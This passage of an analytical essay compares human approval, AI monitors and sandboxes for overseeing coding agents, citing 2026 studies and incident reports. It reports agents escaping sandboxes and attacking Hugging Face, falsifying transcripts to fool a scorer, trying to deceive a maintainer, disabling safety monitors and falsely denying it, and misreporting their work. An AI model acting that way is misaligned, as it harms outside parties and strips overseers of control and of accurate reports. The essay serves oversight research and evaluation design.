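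People designed Apollo's attacks to find where the classifier fails, so they come closer to evasion than the August commands do, but no agent chose them while working on a live task. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists three kinds of test: failures inserted into real sessions, fixed benchmarks, and dynamic "off-policy" tests, in which the harmful behavior doesn't come from the agent's own choices. These tests measure how the classifier responds to supplied attacks, so they can't establish how well a particular agent would choose its own.

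Apollo, which is developing its own oversight product, also raises two design tradeoffs that affect any comparison with human review. A monitor that steps in when a risky change first appears will block a lot of harmless work, but one that waits until the change is about to take effect has fewer chances to stop it. A monitor also needs context to judge an action, but more context makes it slower and more expensive and gives planted instructions more ways to reach it.

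For hijacking, Anthropic commissioned a test from another outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for its monitor to prevent.

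The same test is more informative about the equivalent feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time under the automatic reviewer, so the reviewer seems to have removed roughly two thirds of the danger. Still, 42 of the 720 attacks got through. (OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, and Anthropic notes that this could change them.)

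In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside commentator on software and AI, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the hijacking results and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm. The August study does not address this argument for containment.

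### Harm that the command doesn't show

Independent researchers have since tested auto mode, with less favorable results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as leaked credentials or deleted data. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks without any approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter.

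Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, and they ran the agent inside Claude Code for the auto mode tests but in different software for the tests without approval. Either change could account for part of the difference, so the tests don't cleanly measure Anthropic's product.

The researchers attribute the remaining harm to auto mode's reliance on the text of a command. A command often starts another program, and its text may not reveal what that program will do. In one task, the user asked for a database update and the agent ran the project's own update command, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested exactly that command. A person looking at the permission prompt would have seen the same harmless-looking text.

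Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which first runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection, records what happens, and gives an AI monitor a short report of the effects. If the monitor blocks the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state. In the database task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the monitor blocked the update. The agent then backed up the data and finished the job safely.

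A test of the report's effect used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Without the report, the monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, the monitor blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code and the models stayed the same, harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

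The sandbox improved the monitor by giving it evidence that the agent hadn't written. This undercuts the argument from evasion's assumption that monitoring and containment are alternatives. The sandbox's report would presumably help a human reviewer too, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that. They also acknowledge that neither of their two sets of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to the check.

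### Agents that are harder to monitor

Part of the decline in monitorability that AISI has found concerns written reasoning, and OpenAI researchers including Pachocki expect that part to continue as models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). This matters less for auto mode, whose classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers a test of a monitor that saw only actions. AISI told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 left the weakest sandbox without raising an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested this version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in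 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is difficult to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### How far the August result reaches

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study in the same post that announced auto mode as the new default for most plans. It hired an outside vendor to record the testers' answers, which makes the study more credible, but it doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. The classifier comes with more than 20 rules describing what to block. If the commands resembled the examples in those rules, the test was easier for the classifier than ordinary use would be. The post also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

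The testers had no customers to lose and no colleagues to face after a mistake, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to break. An engineer whose own company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows better what the command would destroy. These differences probably made people perform worse than they would at work, though this study can't show by how much.

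But they probably don't account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers shouldn't have needed to know the business to see the problem in most of them. To match the classifier, they would have had to catch more than six times as many.

The study also covers only one kind of human review, in which a person approves single commands while doing other work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who had to deliver working code fixed 39% of the silent defects, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants rejected a little over half of the wrong answers. Those tasks are too different to compare directly, but the August result is not evidence that an engineer who spends an afternoon on one important change will miss 86% of the problems in it.

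The study provides the least evidence about strategic evasion. The experimenters wrote the dangerous commands, and the testers and the classifier judged the same ones. No agent chose a command because it expected a tester or the classifier to miss it, or tried again after a refusal.

Even so, the numbers put a limit on how far evasion could favor this kind of human review. People missed 86% of dangerous commands that nobody had disguised. An agent trying to evade them could make that only slightly worse. The classifier has much further to fall, but its miss rate would have to rise from 11% to more than 86% before habitual approval did better, even if evasion had no effect on people at all. AISI's results don't show a fall of that size. (The 45% isn't itself a miss rate, because the other attempts include escapes that failed as well as those the monitor caught.)

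### A fair test of evasion

The August study gave people and the monitor the same commands, which is a fair way to compare them on mistakes but would be the wrong way to compare them on evasion. An agent trying to get past a monitor will choose different actions from one trying to get past a person, so researchers have to test each safeguard against the agent's best attempt to evade it. If they showed reviewers the actions that had beaten a monitor, people would look better at catching evasion than they are, because the agent chose those actions to fool the monitor.

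The agent would therefore need a real job, a harmful goal to pursue while doing it, and the same number of attempts and opportunity to learn about each safeguard. Researchers could then test it against the AI monitor, a human reviewer, a sandbox with the permissions its job requires, and combinations of these. For the sandbox, they would have to count harm the agent does through permitted work as well as escapes.

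The test needs at least two groups of human reviewers. One would approve actions under ordinary conditions, while doing other work and after many prompts to approve harmless actions. The other would be engineers who know the system, have time, and can check its state without relying on the agent's account. People who recommend moving effort to human review usually mean reviewers like the second group, but a company that follows their advice may end up with reviewers like the first.

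Researchers would also have to compare how many dangerous actions the monitor and the human reviewer miss when both refuse the same share of harmless ones. Otherwise, a company could make its monitor look better just by letting it refuse more actions.

Such a test would have to be large. In the August study, the classifier missed only 116 commands across 1,053 sessions, and people caught 6 of them. Their true catch rate on such commands was therefore probably between 2% and 11%. A better monitor would miss fewer commands, so researchers would need even more sessions to learn whether people catch the ones it misses.

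Someone other than the vendor should run the test and keep some of the material secret, as Apollo did with its second set of attacks. The results would also go out of date. A new model may behave differently from the day it goes live, as Help Net Security notes, but its monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. Apollo proposes repeating its tests whenever a new version of a monitor appears or the risk from frontier models rises.

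A capable model may behave differently if it suspects a test, even when researchers let it decide whether to evade, and better design may not solve this problem. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

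## Records from deployed systems

Records of everyday use avoid part of this problem because the agent is doing real work and nobody has staged the danger. They also show how people behave when approving an agent's actions is a chore they repeat all day. But researchers using these records can't control who uses which safeguard, and they don't know how many harmful actions there were to catch.

### Prompts and plans

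In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times.

Neither figure proves that people are careless, because nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and a user who studied every prompt would also approve almost all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves requests even more often than people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved 99.1% of real requests inside the company but refused about 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. A good reviewer should approve harmless requests far more often than dangerous ones. People seem to approve both at similar rates, since users approve 97% of everyday prompts and Anthropic's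 testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous ones.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That's probably right, but some of the gap may arise because rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a better one, while refusing a prompt delays work already under way.

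Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they wanted. Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and attention to detail, usually in the middle of another task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, whose most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Users also stepped in often in the almost 18,000 sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), most of them with Claude Code. They corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns.

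So it makes sense to ask people about purpose and scope a few times per task, early enough that changing course is still easy. This works well against misunderstandings but less well against evasion, because an agent can submit a reasonable plan and then do something else. The 39% also isn't evidence that users recognize harmful plans, since most of the plans they rejected may have been harmless but unwanted. A person or an AI monitor still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan, and the monitor could do that much more cheaply.

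### Standing permissions

Many users no longer answer prompts one at a time. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which comes to much the same thing, because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. (Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone with a rule has given something close to blanket permission. On the second, about half have.)

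A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found similar habits within the company, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

These habits matter more than the approval rate for an agent trying to evade review, because it doesn't need to deceive anyone to run a command that a standing rule already allows. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that its classifier can examine the commands they cover, but the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

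Rules that people write with some care may not work well either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either asking them about each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer.

Users who stop approving each action may still oversee the agent. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.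 That can work when an agent drifts off its task over several minutes, but it would have been too slow at PocketOS.

Users grow impatient with containment too. Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks before doing anything outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, so only three reached a person. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced all 720 requests, and Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. In this arrangement, monitoring helps keep containment in place because users face fewer requests.

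A sandbox can also make people less attentive. Three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment. In the survey that followed, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. This is reasonable if the sandbox is secure, but if it has a flaw, a person who relaxed because of it can miss the same action that it fails to stop.

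### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of the 107 who responded, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited attention if their reports are accurate.

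Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in that code.

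Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

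These are correlations in self-reports, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. Still, the results give little reason to expect that warning people about agents will make them read the prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These developers may simply be more careful, but the diffs may also have helped, because unlike a summary, a diff doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work.

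### The shortcuts that experienced developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. All used software agents at work at least weekly, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

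The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and standing instructions in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it went. Those who did look mostly glanced. They relied far more on reviewing the finished work. Some reviewed it thoroughly, including one who said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others used shortcuts, and the study describes four of them.

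| Shortcut | Its appeal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is much shorter than the code | Any departure from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are quick to read | Faults that no test covers |
| Skimming the output, explanations and summaries | There is too much code to read | Small changes, and whatever the summary omits |
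| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | The reviewer doesn't know enough to check | Errors that only a specialist would recognize |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair for small tasks and honest agents. But an agent trying to hide something would benefit from all four, because it helps write the plan, writes the summary, and often writes the tests. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models often make the same mistakes.

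The study covered only 17 developers, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable and these developers mostly gave them small tasks. Larger tasks leave more to review, so developers are probably more tempted to take shortcuts now.

Code that developers have saved to their projects has passed whatever review they gave it, so its flaws give some idea of what review misses. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for security flaws, on the changes saved by developers in their dataset. When an agent had written virtually all the code, the changes introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people had written themselves. Weak review may not explain the whole difference, because people may give agents different kinds of work. The share of sessions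 in which an agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database.

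At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real work, but it has serious weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and someone about to change a production system may prefer to approve each action, as Anthropic recommends. That work would present more opportunities for serious harm than building a prototype in auto mode.

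The comparison also includes only sessions that the pipeline had flagged, so the percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, and the ranking could even be reversed. If, to use invented figures, the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions at more than about 2.6 times the rate of manual sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind the two percentages.

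The 2.4% may leave out some of auto mode's failures. Auto mode's classifier mostly fails by misjudging what the user consented to, and the model that graded the sessions had to make much the same judgment. If the grader made the same mistakes, it would have marked some of these failures as actions the user had requested.

It's also unclear how much the 6.3% reflects human judgment, because with so many standing rules in place, a harmful command in a manual session may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. That would still be evidence against manual approval as people use it, but not against the judgment of someone who reads the request.

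### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's record of its internal coding agents has much better coverage, because an AI monitor produces it. In March 2026 the company reported that its monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including what the agents saw, what they did and their written reasoning. The unread traffic came mostly from custom or local setups that the monitor didn't yet reach. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

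The monitor found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage, scheming, or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, and others that they hadn't. This is good evidence that it noticed more than the staff did, but weak evidence of how much it misses. If employees had reported 20 problems and the monitor had flagged all 20, its true miss rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the problems employees reported were conspicuous enough for a busy person to notice. An agent that hid an action from the monitor would probably have hidden it from the staff too, so neither would have reported it.

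The monitor was one of OpenAI's strongest models, so it might also share blind spots with the agents it monitored. OpenAI reduces this risk by checking each session several times with different monitors, including older models, but models' errors are highly correlated, which suggests that some of the risk remains.

Watching agents in use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This is a strong argument for keeping records of agents in use, but the new evaluations could only draw on failures that had been detected.

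### Evasion that leaves no entry

All of these records leave out failures that nobody reported. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the data exclude problems the developer quietly fixed or never saw.

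In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that something worked when it didn't. Most of these reports may well have been honest errors. But the figure leaves out false reports that the developer believed, which are the kind an evading agent would aim to produce. Agents also seldom corrected themselves. In 91.49% of the cases where the conversation showed how a problem was resolved, the developer had to push back first.

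Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Tang and colleagues found fewer episodes per turn over time, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Agents may have improved, but the decline could also have occurred because developers read less and so objected less, or because agents became better at hiding their failures.

A record that shows no evasion can still be evidence against clumsy evasion. If a monitor has even a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts would all escape notice only about 0.5% of the time. OpenAI's failure to find scheming is therefore decent evidence that its agents weren't attempting it often and indiscriminately. Anthropic's remark in March that it didn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice is similar evidence about its models. But the calculation doesn't hold if the agent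 can tell which attempts the monitor would catch and avoids those. Trębacz and colleagues accept this limit, saying that OpenAI's automatic reviewer shouldn't be understood as protection against scheming. A request from an agent that is hiding its intent may look harmless, and the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

If operators keep complete logs that the agent can't alter, a better monitor may later find something in a session that looked clean at the time. Few developers seem able to do this, since only 41 of the 203 in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

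## Incident reports from 2026

An incident report starts from a failure that somebody noticed. Investigators use the logs to work out which safeguards were running, which ones failed and how long it took anyone to respond. These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, but they are the best evidence of what happens after a safeguard fails.

### Three warnings before a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Between July 11 and July 13, agents from this test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),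 an internal research model that the company never intended to release was behind most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that it allowed them to use.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this evaluation. The evaluation also lacked the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. The company had left some of these safeguards out deliberately to measure what the models could do. That left general security monitoring, which looks for things like odd network traffic, and the staff who respond to its alerts.

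The main dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The significance doesn't reach the leaders who later handle the July 5 alert |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
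| July 5 | Another alert follows an outage | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and close the holes they know about |
| July 7–8 | The evaluations resume, and agents are back on the internet within about a day | No response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
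| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the evaluation |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | It tells Hugging Face, then the public |

The July 19 alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and it took another day to connect that activity to the intrusion.

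Hugging Face had noticed the attack much sooner. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* quotes the company saying that it uses language models to sort through its security data, and that this exposed the attack. So AI monitoring of a sort did catch these agents, but Hugging Face, the victim, was running it.

People at OpenAI had three chances to act before the breach, the first more than six weeks ahead, the second 14 days ahead and the third six days ahead. The responders on June 27 had identified the message board, yet the leaders in charge on July 5 didn't know about it. No agent had to deceive any of these people. They had the evidence, but those who understood it best either didn't have the authority to stop the evaluation or didn't think they needed to stop it.

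The repair in early July also shows that fixing a boundary can do little good if the agents behind it haven't changed. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, and the agents soon found another. Its technical report recommends several independent controls, so that agents would have to get past all of them "simultaneously." That advice is sensible, but in the timeline agents got past controls in stages, keeping the access they gained at one stage and building on it at the next. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

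### An alarm tested in hindsight

OpenAI says that if the reasoning monitors it had deployed by August had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One of them wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, and even a simple monitor that reads reasoning should be able to flag that.

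But the test was easier than the one the monitors would have faced in July. For its review of past transcripts, OpenAI used its investigation's findings to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior involved in the incident. If the monitor behind the claim includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that was used to improve it. It would be more informative to run the early July version on the same transcripts, or the improved version on an incident its developers hadn't studied.

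The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, and the monitor wrongly paged the security team about one in every 1,000 harmless agents, the team would get about 20 false pages along with the real one. It might treat them all the way it treated the June 27 alert.

That earlier alert is the best reason for doubt. OpenAI had a warning 14 days before the breach and let the evaluation continue, so a warning one day before would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Under rules the company has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a day would have been plenty of time to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps not to keep the agents off the internet, which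 they had reached three days before the breach.

OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This result is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI built the reviewer for everyday coding rather than for this incident. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either result.

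### Hiding from the scorer

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at the company studying how the agents behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

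The agents tried hard to hide their cheating, mostly from ExploitGym's automated scorer rather than from people. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

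At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully falsified some of the output. All the falsifications METR saw were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. In a summary with the same title, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

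OpenAI's technical report agrees that there was little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This appears to contradict the falsified output in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied to the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different records. The difference matters because a monitor that reads an altered transcript is judging evidence that the agent has falsified.

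These findings support the first step of the argument from evasion better than most experiments do. The agents chose to evade without being told to, and they did so on a large scale. Their target was an automated reader of transcripts, which is close to an AI monitor.

However, the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but it raises the possibility that training had left them unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. The agents' openness makes the hindsight test of the reasoning monitors less impressive, because the monitors read the one part of the record that the agents weren't trying to falsify.

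The agents spent days trying to evade a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only whether the answer was right, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Meanwhile, they apparently gave little thought to the people who might read their transcripts afterward. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent's evasion will target the safeguards that are actually running.

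OpenAI defined the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so they couldn't check the claim about the monitors.

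### The maintainer who refused

AISI's own incident began on July 25, during its tests of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them broke out of the sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't built any monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran, but on the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Detection had taken up to three days, but staff began looking at the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour.

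In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the volunteer maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. This is about the best evidence for human review in any of the incidents, because the agent was trying to get past a person and no one had told it to deceive. Unreported failures are also less of a concern here than in most success stories, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs and would probably have found out if the maintainer had approved the code.

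But this case involves only one maintainer and one agent. The maintainer knew the project, could examine the code, and was dealing with a stranger who hadn't earned any trust. An engineer checking the work of a company's own coding agent is in a different position, since the agent has probably been right many times before. AISI is also cautious about the result, saying that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

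### A sealed environment that was open

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

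Containment failed here because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the evaluation environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. No model had to break through any barrier to get access.

The review identified all three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April, so at least 85 days had passed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed. The only quick response came from a public software registry, whose security systems automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after a model published it in one of the incidents. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

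The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they reacted differently when the evidence began to suggest otherwise. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Relying on a model to notice and stop would therefore have worked in only one of the three incidents.

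In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed weak operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterward.

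Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It now wants someone to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. The same post mentions a failure of human review elsewhere in the company. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but in some cases reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

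Irregular's open connection affected OpenAI too. In an August 4 statement on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models broke into a real website from Irregular's environment after mistaking the site for a simulated target. A contractor's error had defeated containment at two competing companies. Asking each company whether its sandbox was sealed wouldn't have revealed the error, because both believed it was.

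### Agents that weakened the monitoring

Of these incidents, the October cases come closest to a direct contest between an agent and an AI monitor. They happened during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, with no cybersecurity test to encourage bad behavior.

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post any messages while searching. The agent at first decided, correctly, that this instruction didn't cover the safety monitor's alerts. It later treated the instruction as a reason to suppress them, although a second agent working under it had warned against doing so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

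On October 6, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but the new version had no monitor. The agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

That user asked the right question, as a careful reviewer should, but they asked the agent, and it gave a false answer. They would have found the true answer by looking at the changed code.

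Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither received the top severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched new work with monitoring turned off.

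OpenAI has updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to stop any work that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. Both measures limit what an agent can do to its monitor, and monitoring depends on containment for that protection.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Safeguards in place | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
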